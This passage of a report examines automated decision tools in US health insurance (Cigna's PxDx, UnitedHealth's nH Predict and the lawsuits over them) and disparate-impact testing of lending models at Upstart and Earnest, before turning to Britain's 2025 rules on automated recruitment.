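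Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who led the development of PxDx, defended it on different grounds. He acknowledged that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims, but argued that Cigna had a right to deny them, that individual reviews would have required many more doctors, and that everyone benefits when insurers do not pay for unneeded care. This argument is reasonable if the list is correct for every patient. If a test is never useful for a certain diagnosis, reading the patient's file will not change the result. The argument fails when the reason for a test is in the file but not in the diagnosis code. Van Terheyden's doctor had ordered the test because of a suspected deficiency, which a reviewer could have seen by opening the file.

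Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that PxDx, as the reporter described it, raised "some red flags". State law requires medical directors to be objective and flexible in each case, and the regulator thought a doctor who only rubber-stamped the software's output would find that difficult.

### The lawsuit against Cigna

Patients sued Cigna in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California in July 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), they accuse its doctors of using PxDx to deny thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". On 31 March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let part of the case continue.

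Thomson Reuters' *Challenge to Use of Automated Algorithm in Benefit Decisions Allowed to Proceed* reports that the patients' claims for unpaid benefits failed because the patients had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. Some claims survived under the federal law on employee benefits, which imposes duties of care and loyalty on those who run a plan, and under California's unfair competition law. But the judge dismissed three of the six plaintiffs because, Courthouse News reports, Cigna said PxDx had not evaluated their claims.

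Those three could not easily have known this beforehand, because a denial letter signed by a doctor looks much the same whether or not the doctor read the file. Several insurers have used this defence, and *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat*, a Bloomberg Government article, notes that patients can find it hard to disprove. Uber's drivers had the same problem in Amsterdam until the court of appeal expected Uber to support its account with evidence.

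Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by August 2026, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) by the two sides' lawyers. The stipulation names two remaining plaintiffs. The lawyers proposed a deadline of 29 October 2026 for them to ask the court for permission to represent other patients as a class. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar lawsuit about PxDx is under way in Connecticut, and the two cases share documents and witnesses.

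### nH Predict and the length of a nursing stay

PxDx concerned small bills for tests patients had already received. The UnitedHealth dispute is over whether elderly people could stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. The patients belong to Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run under contract with Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth reviews their stays.

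naviHealth developed a program called nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need care. It compares the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million earlier patients. In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), patients and bereaved families allege that UnitedHealth used these estimates in place of doctors' judgement to cut off payment. Citing the health news site STAT, they allege that staff had to keep stays within 1% of the predicted number of days and that UnitedHealth disciplined or dismissed those who deviated.

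If the target applied to each patient, staff would have no discretion, because 1% of a predicted 20-day stay is about five hours. The target may instead have applied to all of an employee's cases combined. An employee with 50 such patients could then exceed the 1,000 predicted days by ten. One patient with an infected wound might use all ten, leaving no extra days for the next patient who recovered slowly unless another left earlier than predicted. Either way, UnitedHealth would be rewarding staff for following the software's predictions, whether or not those predictions were right.

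In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group denies that it had such a target or punished staff for missing it. A spokesperson said in 2023 that the company did not use the tool "to make coverage determinations", the Wisconsin Law Journal (2025) reports.

UnitedHealth Group gave a fuller account in February 2026 in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). About 2,000 care coordinators (nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals) can approve a stay but cannot deny one. If they are unsure whether a stay is necessary, they refer it to one of about 122 physicians, who applies Medicare's criteria to the patient's records without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators use the program mainly to plan for a patient's discharge, for instance by arranging care at home.

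This procedure is good in principle because only a physician can deny coverage, but the software could still influence who loses coverage and when, even if every physician decides carefully. UnitedHealth says that coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates on which they review whether a stay is still necessary. A physician may therefore review the case of a patient with a predicted stay of 14 days much earlier than that of a patient with a predicted stay of 40. UnitedHealth could measure this influence by comparing patients with similar medical records but different predictions. It would need to keep the prediction, the date of each referral, the documents the physician opened and the result, including cases where the physician approved a longer stay.

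One of the plaintiffs, Glennette Kell, had emergency surgery in August 2023 that left one leg immobilised by a metal frame. Kell's doctor recommended about three months of nursing care, but UnitedHealth ended coverage after about two weeks. An independent reviewer reversed that decision on 27 September, but UnitedHealth had issued a second denial the day before. Kell lost the later appeals and paid about $10,000. Kell says the company refused after each denial to name the doctor who made the decision.

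If that is accurate, Kell could not even find out whether the person who decided was qualified. The case also shows a weakness in reviewing recurring decisions only on request. A successful appeal restores payment for past days, but the insurer can stop paying again the next day.

### The promise that physicians decide

On 13 February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the patients' seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides most state law on Medicare Advantage plans. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) left only the claims for breach of contract and of the related duty of good faith. They survived because UnitedHealth had told customers in writing that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" decide on their care. According to the Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage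 advances*, Tunheim considered this a matter of "basic contract principles".

The court can therefore decide whether UnitedHealth kept its promise without deciding whether any patient needed another week of care. It may still have to decide how much attention a physician must give a case for the decision to count as the physician's. An insurer could avoid similar claims in future by rewriting one sentence of its contract, but it could not avoid a duty imposed by law this way.

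Patients must normally complete Medicare's appeals process before they sue, and none of these plaintiffs had. Judge Tunheim waived the requirement because they alleged that UnitedHealth answered successful appeals with new denials and paid the few claims that got near the end of the process, so that no case ever reached a court. At that stage he had to assume these allegations were true.

In March 2026 the same court required UnitedHealth to disclose much of the evidence that would show how its staff worked. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires the company to hand over documents on the goals of nH Predict and on whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions. UnitedHealth must also disclose how it has evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators and medical directors since November 2017, and what its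 internal AI Review Board did to oversee the program. It can keep the source code secret, but this probably does little harm to the plaintiffs' case, since the code could not show whether employees were penalized for disagreeing with a prediction.

The order also cites a 2024 Senate report, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This is consistent with the plaintiffs' account but does not prove it. UnitedHealth began using naviHealth's staff and software at the same time, so the figures don't show how much each contributed. Stricter review may also have led to more denials of stays that were unnecessary.

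UnitedHealth filed its latest answer on 4 September 2026, when the court had not yet certified a class. The *Scheduling Order* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their expert evidence. The most recent filing on Georgetown Law's list is another scheduling order, dated 18 September. No court has yet ruled on whether nH Predict or PxDx replaced a doctor's decision.

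### What appeals reveal about wrong denials

The plaintiffs say that nH Predict has a "90% error rate". They base this on the allegation that more than 90% of denials are reversed when patients appeal, and they also allege that only about 0.2% of patients do so. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals, of which 180 succeed and 20 fail. The known wrong denials are then 0.18% of the total:

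0.002 × 0.9 = 0.0018

Nobody has re-examined the other 99,800 denials. If all of them were correct, the error rate would be 0.18%, and if all were wrong, it would be 99.98%. The plaintiffs' 90% would apply to all denials only if appealed denials were as likely to be wrong as the rest. Patients with a strong case may be more likely to appeal, which would make 90% too high. But the sickest patients may be too ill to appeal, and their denials could be among the worst mistakes.

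The two figures also describe different groups. The 0.2% comes from a study by the health research organisation KFF of plans sold on the public insurance marketplaces, not Medicare Advantage plans. Rogin reported for PBS that companies issued more than 49 million denials in 2021 and that customers appealed about 0.2% of them. The plaintiffs cite no data for the 90% figure and plead it only "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use when they lack direct proof. UnitedHealth denies the allegation.

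Better figures are available for Medicare Advantage as a whole. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* analysed requests for prior authorisation, meaning the insurer's approval before treatment. KFF published the analysis on 28 January 2026, according to the American Hospital Association's summary, *MA insurers made 53 million prior authorization determinations in 2024* (2026). Insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests, or 7.7%.

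| | Alleged in the UnitedHealth complaint | All Medicare Advantage insurers, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of denials appealed | 0.2% | 11.5% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 90% | 80.7%, fully or partly |
| Known reversals, as a share of all denials | 0.18% | 9.3% |
| Highest possible share of wrong denials | 99.98% | 97.8% |

Insurers thus reversed about 380,000 denials, and about 3.6 million went unchallenged. The share of denials that patients appealed has risen from 7.5% in 2019, but the range of possible error rates is still far too wide to be useful. These figures also cover many kinds of treatment and all insurers, so they do not measure the accuracy of nH Predict.

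A denial reversed on appeal may have been reasonable on the evidence first available, for example if the patient's doctor left out a scan and sent it with the appeal. Insurers should therefore record whether each successful appeal relied on new evidence or on the same file. If most succeed on the same file, the first reviewers are probably not reading carefully.

Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, 300,000 denials would lead to 15,000 appeals, and the other 285,000 people would pay the bill or argue with their doctor about it. In a letter to Cigna, the congresswoman Cathy McMorris Rodgers cited a reversal rate of about 80% for denied prior authorisations. According to a later ProPublica report, she argued that if PxDx denials were similar, patients were paying for care that their insurance should have covered. That is plausible, but someone who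 cannot get an operation has more reason to appeal than someone with a $350 bill, so the two groups may differ a great deal.

The low appeal rate gives insurers a financial reason to deny too many claims. Howrigon told ProPublica that, from a cost perspective, it made sense to deny everything and see which claims came back. An insurer could estimate its real error rate by having independent doctors re-examine a random sample of unappealed denials.

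### Who must decide under SB 1120 and Medicare's rules

California's Senate Bill 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, took effect on 1 January 2025. State law already allowed only licensed physicians and other licensed professionals competent in the clinical issues to deny care on grounds of medical necessity. SB 1120 also bars an insurer's artificial intelligence, algorithm or other software tool from denying, delaying or modifying care on those grounds. The professional who decides must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

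PxDx, as the former employees described it, would fail this test, because a doctor who has not opened the file cannot have considered the patient's history. Cigna's argument that PxDx is not an algorithm would not help Cigna, since SB 1120 also covers other software tools. The act also forbids tools that base decisions solely on data about groups of patients, which is close to how the plaintiffs describe nH Predict. Insurers must periodically review how their tools perform and let state regulators inspect the tools.

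SB 1120 sets no minimum time per case and does not require a log of what the doctor opened. If a doctor signs a denial after ten seconds with the file on screen, a regulator would have to argue about how long it takes to "consider" a medical history. Even a doctor who reads the whole file may defer to the software, a tendency researchers have tested in experiments. Arizona's House Bill 2175, in force since mid-2026, addresses this more directly. It requires a medical director to review each such denial individually and to exercise independent medical judgement rather than rely solely on someone else's recommendation.

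State laws of this kind do not protect everyone. Federal standards override them for Medicare Advantage, so a patient in a California nursing facility with a UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage plan cannot rely on SB 1120. Federal benefits law also exempts self-funded employer health plans from most state insurance rules, even when a company such as Cigna handles the claims.

Medicare has its own rule for Advantage plans, published in April 2023 and applicable since January 2024. Insurers must base decisions about medical necessity on the patient's history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes. A physician or another professional with expertise in the relevant field must review any denial on those grounds before the insurer issues it. In February 2024 Medicare's administrators explained that an insurer may use software to predict the length of a stay, but may not end coverage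 based on that prediction alone.

UnitedHealth says its coordinators stopped using nH Predict for prior authorisation in May 2023, a month after Medicare published the rule, though it does not say why. They still use it for patients already in a nursing facility. Medicare's guidance does not clearly forbid this, because a prediction that only determines when a physician reviews the case is not by itself the basis for ending coverage.

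## Testing loan decisions for unfair results at Upstart and Earnest

Cigna's doctors could have caught wrong denials by opening the patients' files. But staff who read every file carefully can still miss unfairness that is visible only across many decisions. One form of it, known in American law as disparate impact, occurs when a seemingly neutral policy disadvantages a protected group, such as people of one race or sex, in a way that the company's business needs do not justify.

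Outsiders looked for disparate impact at two American companies. The law firm Relman Colfax monitored Upstart, an online lending platform, from December 2020 to March 2024 and found that its model approved Black applicants markedly less often than white ones. The attorney general of Massachusetts investigated the student loan company Earnest, which agreed in July 2025 to pay $2.5 million and test its models every year. A year later the federal government removed disparate impact from its main regulation on credit discrimination, though some state laws and federal housing law still cover it.

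### What a single file cannot show

The invented lender with 10,000 applicants refused people from one district twice as often as everyone else, although each file could look reasonable on its own. A rule that takes points off applicants whose college has many former students in default can create a similar gap between Black and white applicants, even if the software applies it correctly every time. An underwriter can find the gap only by comparing the two groups' approval rates, because no single file contains them.

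Machine learning makes such patterns harder to spot because variables that are harmless on their own can cause a disparity in combination, as Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021) explains. Relman Colfax tested Upstart's variables one by one and found no evidence that any of them stood in for race. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI* therefore goes too far in arguing that the opacity of many models makes it impossible to detect whether they use protected characteristics. But Relman Colfax could not test the combinations that the model forms internally. Comparing results across groups avoids this difficulty because it requires only the decisions and the applicants' groups.

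### The approval ratio

Suppose a lender approves 60% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants. The approval ratio, which lawyers call the adverse impact ratio, is:

0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70

A ratio of 1 means that the lender approves both groups equally often. This lender's ratio is below 0.80, a common warning line that comes from a rule of thumb the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission developed for hiring.

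With few applicants, a gap in approval rates could be due to chance. If the lender approves 30 of 50 white applicants and 21 of 50 Black applicants, the difference is 1.8 standard deviations from zero, below the usual threshold of two. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the same approval rates would differ by eight standard deviations.

Even a gap that is clearly not chance doesn't prove discrimination. The lender might approve people with the same income equally often, whatever their race:

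| | Share of white applicants | Share of Black applicants | Approval rate for both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher income | 60% | 24% | 80% |
| Lower income | 40% | 76% | 30% |

These figures produce exactly the approval rates of 60% and 42%, so the whole gap comes from the difference in incomes. The lender should still investigate, because it may be giving income more weight than it needs to predict repayment, or another measure might predict repayment just as well with a smaller gap in approval rates.

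The traditional legal test for disparate impact has three steps. First, a challenger must show that the model disadvantages a protected group. The lender must then show that the model serves a legitimate business need, such as predicting who will repay. Even then, the model is unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would meet the same need. A ratio of 0.70 is evidence only for the first step. Relman Colfax calculated its ratios without adjusting for income or credit history, because an adjustment would have hidden the effect of criteria that a better model might not need.

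### How Relman Colfax tested Upstart

Upstart's software assesses applicants for loans from partner banks and investors, using education data as well as credit records. In February 2020 an advocacy group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, concluded in a report that people who had attended historically Black or Hispanic-serving colleges paid more for loans than otherwise similar applicants. Upstart disputed this, and several senators wrote to the company. On 1 December 2020 Upstart, the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (LDF), a civil rights organisation, appointed Relman Colfax as a neutral monitor. LDF announced a two-year project, but it lasted more than three years.

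Before the tests began, Upstart switched from grouping colleges by their students' average entrance exam scores to grouping them by their graduates' incomes. It also adjusted the incomes for colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to the same racial minority. If graduates of such a college earned 10% more than the average for these colleges, Upstart treated their incomes as 10% above the average for all colleges. Relman Colfax did not measure the effect of these changes, so its results cannot show whether the original complaint was justified.

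Upstart's model predicted how likely each applicant was to default or to repay early, which costs lenders interest. The software turned the prediction into an interest rate and rejected the applicant if the rate was above every eligible bank's maximum. To isolate the model's effect, Relman Colfax assigned all applicants the same loan amount and term and applied the limits of one large partner bank.

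Upstart did not know its applicants' race, so it used Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding to estimate it from their surnames and addresses. An applicant with a 50% chance of being Black and a 50% chance of being white counts as half a person in each group. If three applicants, each either Black or white, have a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of being Black, and the lender refuses only the first, the estimated approval rate is (0.5 + 0.1) / 1.5 = 40% for Black applicants and (0.5 + 0.9) / 1.5 = 93% for white applicants. A real estimate needs far more than three applicants, but the calculation is the same.

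An approval ratio does not work for prices, so Relman Colfax compared interest rates with the standardised mean difference:

difference = (average rate for the group − average rate for the comparison group) / standard deviation of all rates

If loan rates average 19.5% for Black applicants and 18% for white applicants, and the standard deviation is 6 percentage points, the difference is 0.25 standard deviations. Relman Colfax treated a difference above 0.30 as serious.

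For approvals, it set the warning line at 0.90 instead of 0.80. It reasoned that a hiring process is hard to change and test, while a lender can adjust an automated model and calculate the effect. A stricter line is therefore sensible, because the lender can investigate smaller gaps at a reasonable cost.

Among applicants in the first quarter of 2021, only the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90. The model also approved women less often than men, but by a smaller margin. It approved Hispanic and Asian applicants more often than white ones, and applicants aged 62 or over more often than younger ones. Black, Hispanic and female applicants had somewhat higher interest rates, though no difference exceeded 0.30. Upstart called approval gaps for Black applicants "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities", according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving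 AI models after report finds race approval disparities*. Those inequities may well explain the gap, but that doesn't show whether Upstart could have reduced it.

### The search for a less discriminatory model

Relman Colfax and its statistical consultants therefore looked for a model that predicted about as well with a smaller gap. They used optimisation software to try many combinations of Upstart's variables and adjusted the model's training settings. They trained each version on Upstart's past loans and calculated its prediction error and approval ratios. They ruled out versions that predicted meaningfully worse or created a serious new gap for another group.

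Such a search can succeed because variables often overlap. If a college's default rate adds little to a prediction of repayment based on an applicant's income and debts, dropping that rate may noticeably narrow the gap and reduce accuracy only slightly.

The difficult part was deciding how much accuracy a lender should give up. Upstart measured error in points on a confidential scale. It divided its past loans into parts and tested the model on each part after training it on the others. The error varied between parts, so the average was uncertain. Relman Colfax calculated a standard error of 10 points, meaning that repeating the test with other data would give an average within 10 points of the first about 68% of the time. It would accept an alternative model whose average error was no more than 10 points higher.

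Relman Colfax published the results in a later report under the same title, Relman Colfax (2022), which concentrates on two of the alternatives:

| Change from Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 4.8 points higher | 15.3 points higher |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher, reaching at least 0.90 |
| Loans that applicants accept | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
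| Expected profit for lenders and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |

Upstart earns a fee on each loan, so either model would have raised Upstart's income while its partners bore the expected loss. The profit estimates assume that Upstart's existing model predicted every risk correctly. Relman Colfax knew this assumption was false, and its tests suggested that all three models overestimated defaults.

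Relman Colfax also tested whether a small loss of accuracy would last. It trained a simplified version of Upstart's model and a less discriminatory alternative on loans made before December 2018. On other loans from the same years, the alternative's error was 8.9 points higher than the simplified model's. On loans from early 2019, it was only 0.4 points higher, and the alternative did better in two of the five parts of the data. But the firm had used data up to 2021 to choose which variables to drop, which may have helped the alternative with the 2019 loans.

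Relman Colfax would probably have recommended Model 2, which predicted defaults as accurately as the existing model. But Upstart updated its model before the firm finished its analysis, so the firm instead recommended that Upstart apply the same method to later versions. Any outside review faces this problem, since a company can replace a model faster than a monitor can test it.

### Where Upstart and its monitor disagreed

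By the time of the final report (Relman Colfax, 2024), Upstart had adopted nearly all of the recommendations, including the 0.90 warning line and the search for alternatives. Upstart and Relman Colfax never agreed on how accurate an alternative must be.

Suppose an alternative model's error is about 5 points higher than the existing model's in each of 15 comparisons. Upstart would reject the alternative because such a consistent difference is unlikely to be chance. Relman Colfax would accept it because 5 points is less than the 10-point uncertainty in the existing model's average error. Relman Colfax argued that if Upstart was willing to use a model that might turn out 10 points worse than expected, it had little basis for calling a 5-point difference unacceptable.

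Upstart has the better method for finding out which model is more accurate. Much of the uncertainty affects both models equally. A recession, for example, would raise the error of both, and the alternative could still be 5 points worse. The 10-point limit also depends on how Upstart runs its tests. With 15 test results instead of five, Relman Colfax's own calculation would have reduced the limit to about 5 points.

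But a consistent difference can be too small to matter, and Upstart's test doesn't measure whether it is. Relman Colfax, the monitor, warned that if an alternative must be exactly as accurate as the existing model, lenders will rarely adopt one, and an elaborate testing programme risks "becoming window-dressing". The existing model starts with an advantage because its designers chose it for its accuracy. Upstart said its stricter approach could still reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor did not verify this.

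Setting a limit on the loss of profit or accuracy before the search would address both objections. Relman Colfax reports that some lenders already have such a limit. If they would keep using a model whose accuracy had fallen by 5%, they accept a less discriminatory alternative that is up to 5% less accurate.

Upstart also developed a new search method, in which a second model detects disparities and helps to reduce them. Citing the cost, Upstart planned to use the method for approval gaps only if the ratio fell below 0.80 or if the lending model was also overestimating a group's defaults. Relman Colfax recommended using it for every ratio below 0.90 if it worked.

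### Random samples, drift and reversals

Approval ratios do not reveal individual mistakes, such as a debt in the wrong person's file, if these are spread evenly across groups. A lender can look for them in a random sample. If a share *p* of decisions is wrong, the chance that *n* random files contain no wrong decision is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a chance *c* of finding at least one, the lender needs:

n ≥ ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

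If 2% of decisions are wrong, a lender must check 149 randomly chosen files to have a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong decision, since ln(0.05) / ln(0.98) = 148.3. If 0.5% are wrong, it must check 598.

The formula works only if the reviewer recognises every wrong decision. A reviewer who notices half of them would need 299 files instead of 149. The sample may also include very few people from a small group. If 5% of applicants are over 62, a sample of 149 will include about seven of them, so a lender worried about older applicants should draw a separate sample of that group. Estimating how common an error is also takes a larger sample than finding one example of it.

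A model that was fair and accurate at first may not stay that way, because applicants and economic conditions change, which modellers call drift. Suppose a lender expected 8% of January's borrowers to default within a year and 12% did. The model now underestimates risk, and the lender should find out why before it makes many more loans. The lender should also compare predicted and actual defaults for each group. If the model predicted that 10% of Black borrowers would default and only 7% did, it is probably refusing some Black applicants who would have repaid.

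Defaults take months to appear, so the lender also needs earlier warnings, such as a monthly approval ratio. At Upstart, the ratio for Hispanic applicants was favourable in the monitor's figures for early 2021 but unfavourable, though still above 0.90, in Upstart's later figures up to early 2022. A lender that tested its model only once would have missed this change, though part of it may come from differences in how the monitor and Upstart calculated the ratio.

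A reversal log lists the decisions that reviewers changed, with the original result, the new result and the reason. If 120 of 200 reversals in a month concern the same data supplier, the lender can correct that supplier's data for everyone, including people who never complained. The log can also reveal bias among the reviewers. Suppose a model approves 50% of white and 50% of Black applicants, and staff then reverse 20% of the refusals of white applicants but only 4% of those of Black applicants. The final approval rates are 60% and 52%, a ratio of 0.87. Testing the model alone would miss this gap.

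### What Massachusetts alleged about Earnest

Until 2018, Earnest's underwriters could override its models on both approvals and prices. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleges in its settlement, the *Assurance of Discontinuance*, that Earnest had no written policy on how to make such exceptions and no practice for recording them. Earnest's official policy required a senior credit officer or committee to approve each exception, but this did not happen. Earnest denies the allegations and did not admit breaking the law.

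Underwriters had a five-page list of factors to consider, with no instructions on how to weigh them. They could, for instance, offer someone with a job at a top law firm a lower rate than the model's score indicated. Some applicants with similar finances got different results, and staff discussed in internal messages the biases of individual underwriters.

These underwriters had and used the authority that Uber's and Foodinho's reviewers could not be shown to have. Their involvement would probably have counted as meaningful under the Article 29 Working Party's test if they had considered all the relevant data. But without records, nobody at Earnest could tell whether their exceptions corrected the model's mistakes or favoured people the underwriters liked.

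According to the attorney general, Earnest then designed its model for new student loans at least partly to reproduce its earlier discretionary decisions on refinancing. A model trained to copy human decisions will also copy their biases. It may still appear accurate if it is tested against the underwriters' decisions rather than borrowers' repayment.

Earnest also rejected some applicants automatically, before its main model scored them, under what it called knockout rules. Until June 2023, one of these rules rejected anyone without at least a green card (US permanent residence), regardless of whether they could repay. Until September 2017, the refinancing model also used the Cohort Default Rate, the average default rate for an applicant's college. The attorney general alleged that using this rate penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, and that Earnest had never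 tested its models for disparate impact.

Refused applicants were not always told the real reason, and those who weren't could not contest it. Staff chose reasons from a menu. When the menu left out education data, they picked another reason for applicants whose college had lowered their score. When software generated the reasons, it sometimes failed to produce a specific one, and an employee had to work out why the applicant had been refused without being able to see how the model produced that result.

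### What Earnest has to do and record

Under the settlement, Earnest gave up the Cohort Default Rate and the immigration rule and must report regularly on its compliance, according to *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025). Earnest must also set up an oversight team whose chairperson is responsible for testing, documentation and data. Any employee must be able to report concerns about biased algorithms to this team without reprisals.

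Earnest must test its lending models every year, and again after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee. It must also keep an inventory of its models that lists the data and algorithms used to train each one, along with its settings, dates of use and test results. An investigator could use this inventory to find out which model refused an applicant and whether Earnest had tested it by then.

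For each application, Earnest must keep the data that went into the model, the model's prediction, how the company used that prediction, the decision and any price offered. If the person took out the loan, Earnest must also keep the repayment history. It must keep documentation of algorithmic decisions for four years. The GDPR contains no comparable list, although a European lender could use this one to prove that it complies.

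With these records, Earnest could calculate approval ratios, check for drift and re-examine a random sample. It would still need to estimate applicants' race. To see whether employees' discretion was causing a gap, it would also need to record which employee changed a result and why.

As at Upstart, the repayment history covers only people who received loans. A lender could approve a small random group of applicants just below the cut-off to learn how refused applicants would have repaid. It would lose money on some of these loans but find out whether its cut-off is too high.

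### Objections to testing

Some lenders object that they cannot compare groups they have no data on, and American lenders outside the mortgage market usually do not know applicants' race. Estimates from names and addresses are good enough to find large gaps between large groups, but Relman Colfax considered them too unreliable for Native American and multiracial applicants. Errors in the estimates can also make a gap look smaller. If one in five of the people a lender classifies as Black is white, and one in twenty of those it classifies as white is Black, true approval rates of 60% for white applicants and 42% for Black applicants will appear as about 59% and 46%, raising the ratio from 0.70 to 0.77. The EU's AI Act lets companies use special category data, such as race, for some bias checks, which could make estimates unnecessary in those cases.

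Measures of fairness can also conflict. A model may predict defaults equally accurately for Black and white applicants but still produce an approval ratio of 0.70 if the groups differ in income and debt. To reach 0.90 while approving 60% of white applicants, the lender would have to approve 54% of Black applicants instead of 42%. If the predictions are right, the additional borrowers are riskier than the lender's cut-off allows. But if the model overestimates defaults among Black applicants, correcting the error would improve both accuracy and the ratio. A lender should therefore measure both accuracy and the approval ratio, as Upstart does, and look for alternatives if either shows a problem.

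A change that helps one group may also harm another. Relman Colfax gives the example of a model that would raise the ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 but lower the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98. A rule against any deterioration would block this model, but a lender with a warning line of 0.90 could adopt it because the ratio for women would still be well above the line.

The loss of accuracy is the most serious objection for a lender. Relman Colfax found that less discriminatory models often perform somewhat worse, and an expected 3.6% fall in profit is a real cost. Borrowers can also suffer if a weaker model approves loans they cannot repay, which was one reason the firm was wary of Model 4. But a lender cannot know how much it would lose without searching for less discriminatory models, and software has made that search easier. NCRC's *Joint Letter on Fair Lending and the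 Executive Order on AI*, which Upstart hosts on its website, argues that a comprehensive search is very difficult without machine learning.

### Disparate impact in US lending law now

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex and age. Its implementing rule, Regulation B, referred to an "effects test" from 1977, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* (2026). In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their rules and enforcement.

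On 22 April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a final rule removing the test from Regulation B, and it took effect on 21 July. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. The bureau also restricted special purpose credit programmes, which offer credit to disadvantaged groups. Upstart had proposed one during the monitoring as another way to help such applicants.

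The legal dispute is about whether the 1974 act itself covers unintentional effects. The CFPB reads the act's ban on discrimination "on the basis of" race as referring to a lender's reasons, not the results. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Sixela Investment Group v. Hope Federal Credit Union* (2026), a brief to a federal appeals court, also argues that the act's text precludes claims based on such effects. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (2026), a lawsuit filed in May, argues the opposite, relying on fifty years of contrary practice by Congress, regulators and courts. Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued separately on 29 October. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact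 and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading.

Intentional discrimination remains illegal under the new rule, and other laws on disparate impact are unchanged, according to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026). Mortgage lenders are still subject to the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 covers disparate impact. For personal and student loans, state law now matters most. California, Massachusetts and New Jersey keep strict rules, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*. The attorney general's case against Earnest over college default rates relied partly on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, but it also alleged an unfair practice under the Massachusetts Consumer Protection Act. The state could therefore probably bring a similar case today.

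Lenders are also challenging state rules. Romero (2026) reports in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* that the association has asked a federal court to strike down the rule, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices. In a search like Relman Colfax's, the lender uses race only to compare finished models, and the chosen model applies the same criteria to every applicant. But the lender chooses that model partly because of its effect on a racial group. If a court considered this unlawful, acting on the results of such a search would be risky.

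## Automated recruitment under Britain's 2025 data law

Employers use software to score CVs, tests and recorded interviews, mostly for jobs that attract far more applicants than they can interview. An employer with ten vacancies has to reject nearly everyone who applies, however good its software is, whereas a lender that finds its model too strict can approve more borrowers.

Britain made it easier to automate recruitment decisions in 2026. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the version of the GDPR that Britain kept after leaving the EU, with Articles 22A to 22D. Employers may now let software reject applicants without needing an exception to a ban, as long as they give applicants certain safeguards. On 31 March 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the new articles and a study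 of more than 30 employers. Most of these employers thought their staff decided whom to reject, but the ICO concluded that the software was making those decisions in practice.

### The four new articles

The articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Rejecting a job applicant is a significant decision, so whether the rules on solely automated decisions apply depends mainly on whether a person was meaningfully involved.

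An employer that claims human involvement must also consider how far the decision relies on profiling. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a chapter of the draft guidance, says this is because profiling is often too complex for a reviewer to explain or challenge fully. For example, a recruiter can check a failed typing test against what the applicant typed, but has nothing to compare with a resilience score of 42 calculated from how the applicant played a computer game.

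Article 22B keeps a ban on automated decisions based even partly on special category data, with two exceptions. An employer may make such a decision if the applicant explicitly consents. It may also do so if a substantial public interest condition applies and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by legislation. CVs often contain special category data, such as mentions of union posts, work for religious charities or gaps due to illness.

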